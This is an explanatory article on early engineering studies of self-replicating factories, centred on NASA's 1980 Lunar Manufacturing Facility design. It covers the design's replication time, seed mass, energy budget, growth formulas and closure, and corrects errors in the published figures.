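# Early engineering studies of self-replicating factories and how long they take to copy themselves

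## What is a self-replicating factory, and why did NASA study one?

A self-replicating factory is a set of machines that together can make and assemble another such set. No single machine has to copy itself. For example, a furnace may cast parts for a lathe, the lathe may cut parts for a furnace, and a robot arm may assemble both. Human industry as a whole already reproduces itself in roughly this way, with people doing the thinking and much of the handling. The best-known early attempt to design a small factory that could do this without people came from a ten-week summer study that NASA sponsored in 1980, and the factory was to be built on the Moon.

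The old designs bear on how soon factories could build factories without people once machines can do the thinking, a question that has recently become practical. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that labour has always limited physical production because nobody can manufacture new workers, and calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. The calculation uses government tables of what each American industry buys from every other. The engineers of 1980 instead started with a list of machines and asked what those machines would have to make, how fast, and which parts would still have to come from somewhere else.

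### How a factory that copies itself grows

The equipment that starts the process is called the seed, and the time a factory needs to build a complete copy of itself is its replication time. If a seed has a replication time of one year, and each copy starts building its own copy as soon as it is complete, one factory becomes two after a year, four after two years and 1,024 after ten. An ordinary factory that makes its own weight in goods each year will have made ten times its own weight in goods after ten years.

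In this example the total stock of machines also doubles every year, so the doubling time equals the replication time. That holds only if every factory starts at once and builds one copy alone. If each new factory instead needs a year of setup before it can build anything, the replication time is still one year, but the count runs 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and reaches only 144 after ten years. The doubling time settles at about 1.4 years. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the final report of the NASA study, point out that factories that work together on one copy at a time outgrow simple doubling, because each new factory comes into service sooner and can help build the next.

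All of this assumes that the factory can make all its own parts. Closure is the degree to which a system can supply what it needs to build a copy of itself. Engineers usually give it as a percentage of mass, although a factory also has to supply its own energy and control. The components it cannot make are called vitamin parts, after the vitamins a body needs in small amounts but cannot produce. Microchips and precision bearings are the usual examples.

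Even a small gap in closure can limit growth. If each factory in the example weighs 100 tons and has 95 percent closure, every copy needs 5 tons of imports. In the tenth year of doubling, the 512 new factories need 2,560 tons. Imports have to double every year, so their suppliers must either grow as fast as the factories or hold them back. Robot makers face a mild form of this problem today. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts the average doubling time of robot production at about three years and finds that most components do not limit it. The main exception is the high-precision reducer, a type of gearbox, whose supply currently caps humanoid robot production at roughly 500,000 a year, which is still about 30 times present output.

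### Von Neumann's machine in a sea of parts

Before estimating how fast a machine might copy itself, researchers had to show that the idea made sense. One common objection was that a machine can only make things simpler than itself, just as an assembly line is more complex than the cars it makes. Another was that self-replication leads to an infinite regress. To build a duplicate, a machine needs a description of itself, and because that description is part of the machine, it has to contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

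In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann proposed a thought experiment called the kinematic machine. In the account by Freitas and Gilbreath, the machine moves about in a "sea" of spare parts and carries a memory tape of instructions. It picks up a part and tests whether it is the one the tape calls for. If not, it throws the part back and tries another. Once it has the right part, it finds the next one in the same way and joins the two. It repeats this, without understanding what it is making, until it has built a physical duplicate of itself.

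The duplicate's tape is still blank at this stage. The parent copies its own tape onto it, and the last instruction on the parent's tape is to switch the duplicate on.

The machine avoids the regress by using the tape in two ways. It first follows the tape as instructions, then copies it without interpreting it, so the tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and separately copying it for the daughter cell.

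Von Neumann never worked out the kinematic machine rigorously. His formal demonstration concerned a more abstract version, a pattern on an endless checkerboard of cells that builds by switching cells from one state to another. This settled the logical question of whether a machine could copy itself, but it barely addressed the industrial one, because neither version has to make its own parts. The kinematic machine is supplied with exactly the components it needs, including fairly sophisticated ones.

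The NASA team made up an example that shows how much this concession hides. A row of industrial robots are identical except that all but the first lack a fuse. The first robot takes a fuse from a passing conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts to work. In a sense the robot has reproduced, but nearly all of the work went into the dormant robots before the process began. At the other extreme would be a machine that builds its copy from disordered, loose atoms. Everything that replicates falls somewhere between these extremes, including people, since a human body depends on a highly ordered environment to supply what it needs.

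Freitas and Gilbreath suggest measuring a replicator's position on this scale by the length of the shortest program that can carry out the copying. For von Neumann's checkerboard machine, where every cell is already in place, they cite an estimate of about a million bits. For a lunar factory that has to start from soil, they put the upper limit at about a trillion. Both figures are rough, and the lunar one rests on a design that existed only in outline, but the gap between them is so wide that even large errors would not close it. Most of the difficulty in building a self-replicating factory comes from mining, refining and making parts, which von Neumann's machine never has to do.

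### Woods Hole, 1979

NASA became interested in self-replicating factories because human labour in space was expensive. It estimated that keeping one person in orbit cost about $2 million a year. Astronauts could work outside for only an hour or two a day, so an hour of their labour cost on the order of $10,000, compared with $10 to $100 for a worker on the ground. Machines were the obvious substitute, but NASA was poorly prepared to build intelligent ones. In 1977 and 1978, a study group led by the astronomer Carl Sagan examined the agency's use of computers and concluded that it was 5 to 15 years behind the leading edge.

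In June 1979 the NASA Advisory Council, a senior panel of scientists, engineers, economists and authors, held a workshop at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Robert Frosch, then NASA's administrator, had planned it with the council's chairman because they wanted broader and wilder ideas at the agency. He later called its origins "something of a 'put up job'", in a recollection printed in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the main survey of the field. Frosch spent most of the workshop with the Telefactors Working Group, whose subject was very advanced automation.

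The group recognized that cheaper rockets alone would not make the largest space projects practical. If all the machinery had to be built on Earth, the investment would be enormous and the returns would come late. So the group considered machinery that could copy itself where it was needed. Its sample task was to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, enough for power satellites with a capacity of 500 gigawatts. A 100-ton plant, delivered to the lunar surface for an estimated $1 billion, would need 6,000 years to do this if it stayed the same size, but less than 20 if it first made copies of itself.

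The arithmetic is sound. A million tons in 6,000 years is about 167 tons a year, which means the group assumed the plant could make one and two-thirds times its own weight in solar cells annually. At that productivity, a replicating plant can finish within 20 years if its stock of machines doubles about every year and a half, with roughly the first 18 years used for growth and the rest for making solar cells. That pace seems reasonable given the assumed output. The weak point is that the comparison assumes, without argument, that a plant can make furnaces, robots, computers and its own solar-cell line at a speed comparable to making solar cells alone.

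The group thought a largely automated system might be enough, without complete autonomy, and that even this would come only after a long programme of research. It recommended that NASA identify the smallest feasible system and consider demonstrating one in a laboratory.

### Frosch's speech and the summer of 1980

Frosch was less cautious in public. In September 1979 he told the Commonwealth Club of San Francisco that becoming self-sufficient in space by ordinary means would take an initial investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, and that an idea from the physicist Freeman Dyson offered a way to avoid this. Dyson had been lecturing on self-reproducing machinery since 1970. He thought it belonged in the parts of the solar system where people could not live, because machines of iron, aluminum and silicon "have no need of water" (quoted in Freitas and Merkle).

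Frosch said that 100 tons of machinery, placed on the Moon and left to reproduce for 20 years, would produce an energy plant and manufacturing capacity equivalent to making 20 billion pounds (10 million US tons) of aluminum a year. He chose aluminum because extracting it takes so much energy. If each ton of plant smelts a ton of aluminum a year, the plant has to grow 100,000-fold, which takes between 16 and 17 doublings, or one every 1.2 years. That is somewhat faster than the Woods Hole task required, but of the same order of magnitude.

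Frosch told his audience that the idea depended on being able to build a "replicating or nearly self-replicating machine". He believed the technology already existed and development would take about a decade. In support, he cited theorems more than 15 years old showing that such machines were possible. But theorems in von Neumann's tradition assume that parts are freely available, so they provide no timetable for a factory that mines its own raw materials. A few months later, the magazine *Omni* reported that some NASA officials were embarrassed by the speech and said privately that the agency had no in-depth plan for self-replicating robots.

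In the month of the speech, NASA decided to fund a study of automation as part of the summer programme it ran with the American Society for Engineering Education. First, 23 scientists, professors, NASA staff and science fiction writers spent a week in June 1980 brainstorming at Pajaro Dunes on the California coast, and chose four missions as the most significant. The self-replicating lunar factory seems to have excited them most, partly because hardly anyone had explored the engineering.

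The study itself ran from 23 June to 29 August 1980 at the University of Santa Clara. Its core members were 18 university teachers and 15 NASA engineers. It took roughly 10,000 hours of work and cost under $1 million. According to Freitas and Merkle, the participants began in three teams, whose leaders had informally decided to avoid full self-replication as too controversial. In the third week Frosch arrived and insisted that somebody address it. Four people then broke away to form their own team: Rodger Cliff of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, Georg von Tiesenhausen of its Marshall Space Flight Center, Richard Laing, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and Robert Freitas. All but Cliff had already published on replicating systems.

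*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Long and Healy, 1980), the technical summary that the study's two directors issued that September, describes four teams and no breakaway. Freitas and Merkle say it is an error that there were four teams from the start. Freitas was one of the four people who broke away, so theirs is a participant's account, but he also edited the official report and was well placed to know what happened.

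Only part of the 10,000 hours went into the lunar factory, because that total covered every team. The teams worked on their missions only until the seventh week, when the participants regrouped to assess technologies. Four people working forty-hour weeks from the third week to the seventh would have put in about 800 hours. The true figure is certainly higher, because they had informal help from others at the study and some of them kept developing the designs afterwards, but it is still a small amount of work for the design of a complete industrial system.

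NASA's *Workshop Examines Possible Space Missions for the Next 25 Years* (1980), a press release from the study's last week, explains that the missions were meant to show which technologies needed research, and presents the factory as "an ultimate challenge for advanced automation". NASA had not set out to plan a real mission, so the team could reasonably pick round numbers where it had no data.

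Frosch left NASA in 1981 with the change of administration, and the new leadership did not fund the work. Von Tiesenhausen formally proposed a further study of replicating systems and closure, but apparently nothing came of it. In June 1983, less than a year after the final report appeared, Frosch wrote to Freitas that he was still interested in the subject but knew of no one working seriously on it.

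## What did the 1980 NASA team design, and where did its one-year copying time come from?

The breakaway team produced two designs for a self-replicating factory on the Moon, the more detailed of which was the Lunar Manufacturing Facility (LMF). In this design a 100-ton seed lands, unfolds into a disc 120 metres across and grows outward from its rim. Robert Freitas had a 56-page draft ready by 8 July 1980, about two weeks after the study opened.

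Freitas and Gilbreath report that the seed could copy itself in one year, and that within ten years the factory's output could reach about a million tons a year. The team assumed the one-year copying time and then worked out how big the machines would have to be to achieve it. The million-ton figure rests on the further assumption that all existing factories help build each new one.

### From lunar soil to finished machines

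After the landing, mobile robots put up a small temporary solar array and set out three radio beacons, which let every vehicle locate itself to within a centimetre. The team chose beacons because navigating rough ground by sight was a serious challenge for the artificial intelligence of 1980.

Five paving robots then make the floor. Each weighs 2.4 tons and uses mirrors to focus sunlight on the soil until it melts. The molten soil hardens into basalt slabs one metre square and three centimetres thick. Each robot makes about six slabs a day, so the whole floor takes a year.

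Two mining robots, both 2.2-ton front-end loaders, dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory. The team planned to process 40 kilograms of soil for every kilogram of new factory, so the loaders must bring in about 4,000 tons a year. On the way back, they carry waste to fill the inner edge of the pit, where the paving robots can later extend the factory floor.

The loaders need cameras as well as beacons, because their digging keeps changing the ground. Each loader has a pair of cameras on an arm, and needs software that can recognize boulders and crevasses and judge which route is safe. David Carrier, whose plan for lunar strip mining the team adapted, doubted that a front-end loader could work automatically. The team disagreed, and proposed a program that would take account of about 10,000 factors, ten times as many as PROSPECTOR, an existing program for finding ore.

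The chemical processing sector turns the soil into usable materials. Its main process uses hydrofluoric acid to break down the minerals. The silicon leaves as a gas, while the metals stay behind as fluoride salts. The plant separates these salts and uses sodium to reduce them to pure metal, then recovers the sodium for the next batch. The team designed the sector to produce 18 chemical elements, which they believed were all the factory would need.

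The fabrication sector makes the parts. In *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the final report, the team estimated that industry uses about 300 manufacturing methods and picked four. A casting robot makes plaster moulds for aluminum parts, either from a library of about a thousand sample parts or by carving the shape directly. A laser trims and drills the roughly one part in ten that needs a finer finish. The team included lasers as one option and acknowledged that ordinary lathes and mills might also work. Vapour deposition builds up thin layers of aluminum from vapour to make sheets for solar cells and mirrors. An extruder draws molten basalt into fibres that insulate the wiring. A separate plant makes the electronics.

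Finished parts go to a warehouse. Assembly robots fetch them, fit them together and inspect the result, and mobile robots carry the assembled pieces to the rim and install them. A canopy of solar cells three or four metres above the floor covers the disc and supplies the electricity.

A central computer, partly buried to protect it from radiation, runs all of this. The team estimated that the factory's computers would need about 16 billion bits (2 gigabytes) to operate it and 272 billion bits (34 gigabytes) to store a full description of it, amounts an ordinary phone can now hold. Software was the harder problem, because the team judged that the necessary machine intelligence was beyond the state of the art, though it would be within reach in two or three decades (2000 to 2010). It added that the factory could copy itself without such software if people operated it by remote control from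 Earth or lived at the factory.

### The alternative: separate factories

Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro's design is closer to von Neumann's kinematic machine than the LMF is. It multiplies by adding separate factories, whereas the LMF mainly enlarges a single one. Each factory has a plant that turns soil into bars, sheets and castings, and another that makes parts from them. A production facility assembles some of the parts into useful goods, and a "universal constructor" assembles the rest into the next factory. The constructor has a fixed station that holds the master program and mobile units that do the building. Once a copy is complete, the station transfers the program to it.

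The team thought this design might need gigawatts of power, hundreds of times as much as the LMF seed would. The design's reference version has a solar power station covering tens of square kilometres.

In the growth plans for this design, each factory builds three copies and then switches to making useful goods. If each factory builds all three at once, there are 40 factories after three generations. If it builds them one after another, there are 326 after nine rounds of building. Assuming that building three copies at once takes three times as long as building one, both plans take the same amount of time. The second produces about eight times as many factories because the early copies start building sooner.

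### What the seed weighs

The team estimated the mass and power of an LMF seed that could make 100 tons of its own components in a working year, meaning a year of actual operation. Freitas and Gilbreath give these figures:

| Part of the seed | Mass (kg) | Power (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | 1,000 | not given |
| Paving robots | 12,000 | up to 10 |
| Mining robots | 4,400 | up to 10 |
| Chemical processing | 15,300–76,400 | 380–11,000 |
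| Parts fabrication | 137–20,400 | 0.3–345 |
| Electronics plant | (3,000) | not given |
| Assembly robots | 83–1,150 | 0.1–20 |
| Warehouse, transport and repair robots | 6,000 | 56 |
| Central computer | 2,200 | 37 |
| Solar canopy | 22,000 | none |
| **Total as printed** | **63,100–145,600** | **470–11,500** |

Both printed totals leave out the electronics plant. The other rows add up to 63,120 kg at the low end and 145,550 kg at the high end, which round to those totals. The appendices also give different masses from the table. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* puts the electronics plant at 7,000 kg, and the chemistry appendix puts the chemical sector at 18,200 to 78,000 kg. With these two appendix figures, the seed weighs about 73 to 154 tons.

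The high mass estimate for the parts fabrication sector is about 150 times the low one. The team derived both from earlier studies of space industry, rather than designing the sector machine by machine and adding up the weights. It took the ratio of plant mass to output rate from each study, then applied the highest and lowest ratios to an output of 100 tons a year. The lowest ratio came from a general estimate for heavy industry with human workers, and the highest came from an MIT study of space manufacturing.

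The low figure of 137 kg is impossible for the factory the team describes, because the casting robot alone needs 2,600 kg of plaster and 483 kg of water to set it. The team thought the upper end of the range was probably more appropriate. If parts fabrication weighs 20,400 kg in every case, the corrected range for the whole seed narrows to 93–154 tons. The seed could still weigh 100 tons, but only if the chemical plant's mass is near its lowest estimate.

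Chemical processing also accounts for most of the power budget, from 80 percent at the low end to 96 percent at the high end. Here the team had good reason to prefer the lower figures, because the highest came from processes that work at very high temperatures, while the LMF dissolves its minerals in acid, which takes much less energy.

### Why 100 tons and why one year

The team gave several reasons for choosing a 100-ton seed. NASA could plausibly deliver that much to the Moon, since it was very roughly the payload of four Apollo missions. A much smaller factory would also need some equipment to be smaller than was practical. The smallest practical acid plant weighed about 1,000 kg, and the design already used two of 1,250 kg each. The figure of 100 tons also lay between earlier estimates of 15 to 107 tons for lunar factories that copied only part of themselves and Freitas's own estimate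 of 433 tons for a self-copying interstellar probe. Frosch had also used the figure in his speech. Finally, the team thought a definite number would make an unfamiliar idea easier to grasp.

Freitas and Gilbreath explain the one-year replication time in a single sentence. They call it a "strawman", an engineer's term for a provisional figure offered for criticism, and say that the team adopted it for reasons similar to those for the mass. Freitas and Zachary (1981), in a conference paper on the same design, call it a "trial" value and give the same reason. But two of the reasons for the mass, launch capacity and the minimum size of an acid plant, have no bearing on how fast a factory can copy itself. The reasons that could also apply to the replication time are the convenience of a definite number and perhaps the example of earlier proposals.

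The appendices confirm that the team chose the one-year copying time first and then sized the machines to meet it. One copy requires 4,000 tons of soil, so the two mining robots must deliver an average of 0.127 kg per second over a year of continuous operation. The team assumed a 40 km round trip at 10 km an hour, with half of each robot's time spent on repairs and other jobs, so one trip takes 28,800 seconds. The robots must therefore carry about 3,700 kg between them on each trip. A loader must weigh 1.2 times its load to avoid tipping over, so the pair must weigh about 4,400 kg. A copying time of six months would have doubled this to 8,800 kg.

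The team sized the casting robot in the same way. It assumed that parts would average 100 grams, which it considered cautious, so a 100-ton factory would have a million parts. To cast them all in a year, the robot would have to make a batch of 100 every 52 minutes, or about one mould every 30 seconds. The team thought this feasible because most parts would be simple or would have a pattern in the library. For vapour deposition, it calculated that the aluminum for the solar cells would have to build up at 5.7 micrometres a minute, and noted that commercial equipment already deposited about 50.

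The deadline also limited which elements the factory could use. American industry used 84, and the team estimated that a lunar factory extracting all of them would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, because some are so rare in the lunar soil. Freitas's earlier probe design used all 84 and needed 500 years. The LMF used only 18, which reduced the soil it needed to an amount the team thought compatible with a one-year copy.

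These calculations do provide some evidence of feasibility, because they could have shown that a factory would have to weigh 1,000 tons to copy itself in a year, and they did not. The team concluded that it had "at least tentatively demonstrated" feasibility, but warned that its figures were "only crude estimates".

But the same estimates are also compatible with replication times well below or above one year. At the low end of the printed masses, the factory could copy itself in a little under half a working year. At the high end, it would need about a year and eight months. These figures assume that the seed weighs exactly 100 tons, that the paving, mining, chemical, fabrication and assembly robots and plants must grow in proportion to the speed of copying, and that everything else stays the same.

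This range covers only the sizes of the machines and does not show that a million parts would fit together and work on schedule. To demonstrate that the factory could make all its own parts, the team would have needed a complete list of them. It estimated that such an analysis would take tens of thousands of hours even for a very simple system, more than the whole summer study took.

### Is there enough energy?

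The team listed a nominal power of 1.7 megawatts (MW) alongside the 100 tons of annual output. Over a year, that is about 54 trillion joules, or roughly 540 megajoules (MJ) for each of the 100,000 kg of new factory.

This energy budget looks reasonable. Smelting aluminum on Earth takes about 50 MJ of electricity per kilogram, and the LMF has around ten times that for each kilogram of finished machinery. But it has to process 40 kg of soil to make each kilogram of machinery, which leaves about 13 MJ per kilogram of soil. That is about ten times the energy needed to melt the soil, according to the team's figures for heating and melting basalt.

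The solar canopy limits the power supply. It covers about 11,300 square metres, and the team assumed sunlight of 1,400 watts per square metre, so at most about 16 MW falls on it. To supply 1.7 MW, the cells have to convert about 11 percent of this into electricity when the Sun is overhead, which was realistic even in 1980. To supply 11.5 MW, the top of the team's range, they would need to convert 73 percent, which no solar cell has achieved.

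If a copy took that much energy, a factory with 1.7 MW would need almost seven working years to build it. The one-year replication time therefore depends heavily on the acid process using as little energy as the team expected, which matters more than the uncertainty about mass.

### How the factory reaches a million tons a year

The team gave two sets of growth figures for the LMF. In both, N is the number of factories, or the equivalent mass if one factory has grown larger, and T is the number of working years since landing.

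If each factory builds its copies alone, reaching N factories takes T = 1 + log₂ N working years. The 1 is the first year, when the seed unpacks and the paving robots lay the floor. After that, the number of factories doubles every working year, and log₂ N is the number of doublings. Reaching 512 factories, for example, takes the set-up year plus nine doublings, or ten working years.

If all the factories work together on each new copy, the formula is T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N. Ten factories can finish a copy in a tenth of a year, and once that copy joins them, the eleven can finish the next in an eleventh. For large N, this sum is almost exactly the natural logarithm of N plus 0.58. The number of factories therefore grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7, every working year.

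The difference between doubling and multiplying by 2.7 becomes enormous over time, as these rows from the team's growth table show:

| Working years | Calendar years | Factories, each working alone | Output (tons a year) | Factories, all cooperating | Output (tons a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 1,600 | 83 | 8,300 |
| 10 | 20 | 512 | 51,200 | 12,367 | 1,236,700 |
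| 15 | 30 | 16,384 | 1.6 million | 1,835,426 | 184 million |
| 18 | 36 | 131,072 | 13 million | 36,865,517 | 3.7 billion |

Freitas and Gilbreath write that output could reach about a million tons a year "in just 10 years." This figure comes from the table's cooperating column, and the 10 years are working years, each of which the table counts as two calendar years. Output would therefore reach about a million tons a year after 20 calendar years if every factory cooperated. If each factory worked alone, output after the same 20 years would be 51,200 tons a year, about a twenty-fourth as much.

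Even with full cooperation, the LMF's output after 20 calendar years is only about a seventh of what Frosch had described in his speech.

If each factory copies itself alone, the number of factories doubles in one working year, which is two calendar years. With full cooperation between factories, it doubles in about 0.7 working years, or 1.4 calendar years.

The team does not explain, in the table or the text around it, why a working year takes two calendar years. The most likely reason is the lunar night. Most of the Moon has about two weeks of daylight and then two weeks of darkness, so a factory that depends on solar power would be idle half the time. The paving robots certainly work this way, since they melt soil with focused sunlight and the team says they start work "each lunar dawn". If this is the reason, the factor of two comes from the site and the power source, and a similar factory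 on Earth with a steady electricity supply would not need the second year.

### Errors in the growth figures

The published figures contain three errors. The first is in the formula for the annual output of N factories, which Freitas and Gilbreath print as P = 100 log₂ N. Each factory makes 100 tons a year, so the formula should be P = 100N. For 512 factories, the printed formula gives 900 tons a year, while their table correctly gives 51,200. Freitas and Zachary repeat the incorrect formula.

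Both publications also state that the factory could produce more than 4 billion tons a year after 18 years, roughly humanity's annual industrial output at the time. The table, however, gives 3.7 billion tons for that year.

More importantly, the formula for cooperating factories omits the set-up year. One factory needs a full year to build the second, two need half a year to build the third, and three need a third of a year to build the fourth. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on therefore counts only building time, and the set-up year should be added to it. The column for factories working alone includes that year, so comparing the two columns is not quite fair.

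With the missing year restored, there would be about 4,550 cooperating factories after ten working years, producing 455,000 tons a year. The team also suggested that unfinished factories might help, with each subsystem starting work as soon as it is ready. Even if every new machine contributed immediately, there would be about 8,100 factories, still fewer than the 12,367 in the table. In both cases, output would reach a million tons a year before the end of the eleventh working year, so the correction delays that milestone by less than a year.

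The assumption of full cooperation is much harder to defend. With 12,367 factories all helping, they would have to finish a new 100-ton factory every 42 minutes. They could build thousands of copies at once rather than all working on one, but people or machines would have to divide up the work and move parts between factories spread over about 140 square kilometres. The formula includes no time for this.

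Both formulas also leave out wear, because they assume that all of a factory's output goes into additional machines. If machines lasted ten years on average, replacements would take up about a tenth of the output, and growth would slow only a little. With an average life of one year, a factory working alone would make only enough machines to replace its own.

### Running out of room

Vidya Taneja and Peter Walsh, who analysed factory growth for the summer study, argued that the number of identical factories packed side by side on a flat surface can grow exponentially only for as many generations as each factory has sides, which is four for squares and six for hexagons. After that, factories in the middle have no free side on which to build, and only those at the edge can add new ones. The total then grows with the square of time, which is far slower than exponential growth.

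The team replied that a factory in the middle can still contribute if it can send parts and materials outward. It therefore designed the LMF with two wedge-shaped roads that run from the rim towards the centre and widen as the disc grows, so that the mining robots can always reach the interior. Exponential growth could then continue until the surroundings or the designers stopped it.

There is plenty of soil, since one copy needs about 2,200 cubic metres, or a layer only 20 centimetres deep across the area where the copy will stand. Distance is a greater difficulty. To estimate the mining robots needed, the team assumed a pit 20 km from the centre, which is much farther than a seed with a radius of 60 metres requires. A single disc would reach a radius of 20 km at about 111,000 factories, or after 12 to 13 working years in the cooperating column. From then on, each doubling of the radius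 would double both the length of the trips and the tonnage of mining robots needed to supply every 100 tons of factory.

The growth table ends at 20 working years, with 272 million factories in the column for cooperating factories. Arranged as one disc, they would have a radius of nearly 1,000 km and cover about 8 percent of the Moon. If all the soil still came from the rim, each 100 tons of factory would need about 220 tons of mining robots, so growth would have slowed drastically long before then. The factory could avoid this by building complete seeds and sending them to distant sites, though each seed would presumably need its own set-up year.

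## How much of itself could the lunar factory make?

The growth figures for the LMF assume that the factory can make all its own parts, including its computer chips. If it cannot, each copy has to wait for a delivery from Earth. The NASA team aimed for complete closure. It made a fairly good case that lunar soil contains the right materials, but had much weaker evidence that the factory could turn them into all the parts it needed.

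Freitas and Gilbreath divide closure into three kinds. A factory has matter closure if it can handle and shape materials in all the ways that building a copy requires. It has energy closure if it can generate enough power, in a usable form, to do the work. It has information closure if it can direct the whole process without outside help. A factory can have one kind without the others. For example, an LMF that made all its own parts but took instructions from operators on Earth would have matter closure but not information closure.

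A factory with complete closure still takes in soil and sunlight from its surroundings, so it can copy itself without violating the laws of thermodynamics. It only has to gather the soil and sunlight itself.

Freitas and Merkle argue that complete information closure must be possible, because computer viruses already copy themselves without human direction. This is weak evidence for a factory. A virus only has to direct the copying of some data, on a computer that people have already built, while the LMF's computers would have to direct mining, chemistry and the assembly of about a million parts.

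### Can it make every part, in sufficient number and on time?

The team set three tests for matter closure: whether the factory can make every kind of part (qualitative closure), whether it can make enough of each (quantitative closure), and whether it can make them fast enough (throughput closure).

A factory can pass the throughput test by a very small margin. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* considers using a conventional computer-controlled machine tool for the 100,000 or so parts that would need close machining after casting. At 20 operations per part, the job would take 2 million operations. An existing machine carried out 174 operations on a metal block in 43 minutes, so one such machine could finish the job in 0.94 years. But the paper also describes a Lockheed system that machined parts correctly in only five out of six tries. At that failure rate, the job would take about 1.13 years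 and miss the one-year deadline. The factory would then need a second machine tool and would have to make two for every copy.

The team proposed designing the factory through repeated checks. The designer goes through 11 questions, such as whether the factory can mine all its minerals, make all its parts, inspect them, repair its equipment and supply its own power. Wherever the answer is no, the designer adds a machine that can do the job. That machine has parts of its own, so the designer must ask all the questions again. If the factory is merely too slow, the designer can also change the machines or allow more time for each copy. Once the design has closure, the designer goes through a further round to remove any machines the factory doesn't need. The team thought this would work in theory but found it cumbersome.

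It did apply a simple version to the factory's chemicals. In *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, another appendix to the final report, the team began with the materials needed for structures, electronics and magnets. It then added whatever the factory would need to make those materials, and whatever the factory would need to make the additions.

Boron is an example of such a chain. The factory needs only about 4 kg of it, to give its silicon chips the right electrical properties. But extracting boron takes sulfuric acid, and recovering the sulfur and sodium afterwards takes calcium chloride. Purifying the boron takes chlorine, which comes from treating a rare phosphate mineral with more sulfuric acid. The chain ends there because sulfuric acid is already on the list of chemicals the factory needs.

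The whole list stopped growing at 18 elements, 12 minerals or types of mineral, and 11 other chemicals. The team knew of no significant omissions, but there is at least one small gap. The last step in purifying boron deposits it on electrically heated filaments, and the team had not investigated what to make them from. Tungsten and tantalum are common choices, but neither is among the 18 elements. The filaments would probably weigh less than a kilogram in total, or less than 0.001% of the factory's mass, but without them the factory could not purify boron for its chips this way.

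The computer scientist Michael Arbib had already named the general difficulty the "fixed point problem of components" in a 1969 review, according to *More Recent Developments*, a book chapter on the history of the field. A design reaches a fixed point when everything needed to make its parts is already in the design.

According to Freitas and Gilbreath, the list of parts eventually stops growing if making each part requires, on average, less than one other part that the factory doesn't yet have. Otherwise, the list grows for ever.

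Even if each kind of part requires fewer than one new kind on average, the full list of parts can be very long. If a design starts with N kinds of part and each requires an average of r new kinds, the original parts require rN new kinds, those require r²N more, and so on. The total is N(1 + r + r² + ...), which equals N/(1 − r). The team assumed that the LMF would have about 1,000 kinds of part. A starting list of 1,000 grows to 2,000 if r is 0.5, to 10,000 if r is 0.9, and to 100,000 if r is 0.99.

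In practice r should fall as the list gets longer, because a well-equipped factory already makes most of what a new machine needs. Nearly every machine uses screws, for instance. But without a full parts list, the team could not measure r for the LMF or work out where the list would end.

### How much soil does each copy take?

The team calculated materials closure, the part of matter closure that concerns chemical elements. Freitas and Zachary published the calculation in 1981, and the final report repeats it. The calculation uses the extraction ratio, R, the number of kilograms of raw soil the factory must process for each kilogram of finished factory.

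For a single element n, the extraction ratio is:

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

Here Oₙ is the element's share of the finished factory by mass, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction of it that the chemical plant extracts. One kilogram of factory contains Oₙ kilograms of the element, and one kilogram of soil yields Eₙ × Iₙ kilograms. Dividing the first by the second gives the kilograms of soil needed per kilogram of factory.

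The team assumed the plant would extract 93 percent of each element in the soil. Iron makes up 13.2 percent of the soil in the lunar maria, the Moon's dark plains. If half the factory's mass were iron, it would need 0.5 / (0.93 × 0.132), or about 4 kg of soil for each kilogram of factory. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million of the soil. If 1 percent of the factory's mass were copper, it would need 0.01 / (0.93 × 0.0000144), or about 750 kg of soil for each kilogram of factory.

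The plant can extract both metals from the same soil, so R for the whole factory equals the highest Rₙ of any element in it. A 100-ton copy that was 1 percent copper would take about 75,000 tons of soil, rather than the 4,000 tons in the LMF design. To finish within a year, if the equipment grew in proportion, the mining robots would have to weigh about 82 tons and the chemical plant at least 285 tons, so the factory would weigh far more than 100 tons.

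The LMF design avoids this by using aluminum wires and no copper. *Lunar Demandite*, a later inventory of lunar materials, also lists copper as one of the Moon's main shortages, along with sodium and the halogens, the group of elements that includes fluorine and chlorine. The LMF's acid process needs sodium and fluorine. The team estimated that the soil would supply about ten times as much sodium as the process needed, and enough fluorine even if the plant lost half of it.

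The same formula gives the closure of a factory that processes less soil than it needs. If R is at least as high as Rₙ, the factory gets all of element n it needs, and the element contributes Oₙ to closure. If R is lower, the factory gets only the fraction R/Rₙ, and the element contributes Oₙ × R/Rₙ. The closure of the whole factory is the sum of these contributions over all the elements.

If the factory that is 1 percent copper processes 40 kg of soil per kilogram of its own mass and can get enough of everything else, copper contributes 0.01 × 40/747, or about 0.05 percent, so total closure is 99.05 percent. Each copy is short about 950 kg of copper. To get all its copper from the soil, the factory would have to process nearly 19 times as much soil.

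Freitas and Zachary did this calculation for three lists of elements. One was the list for the LMF, and the other two came from the materials that the United States consumed. One of those two was "demandite", the average mix of non-fuel minerals that people use.

| Composition of the factory | Elements | R for full closure | Soil for a 100-ton copy (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMF | 18 | 45 | 4,500 |
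| Demandite (US consumption, 1968) | 28 | 1,631 | 163,100 |
| US industry, 1972–76 | 84 | 2,984 | 298,400 |

In all three cases, closure passes 90 percent at an R between 2 and 14, which means 200 to 1,400 tons of soil per copy. For a factory built from the same elements as American industry, getting the last tenth of its mass from the soil would multiply the soil needed by more than 200. The study concluded that importing the last 5 to 10 percent from Earth might be cheaper. If complete closure was essential, the designers would have to choose materials that were common in the local soil.

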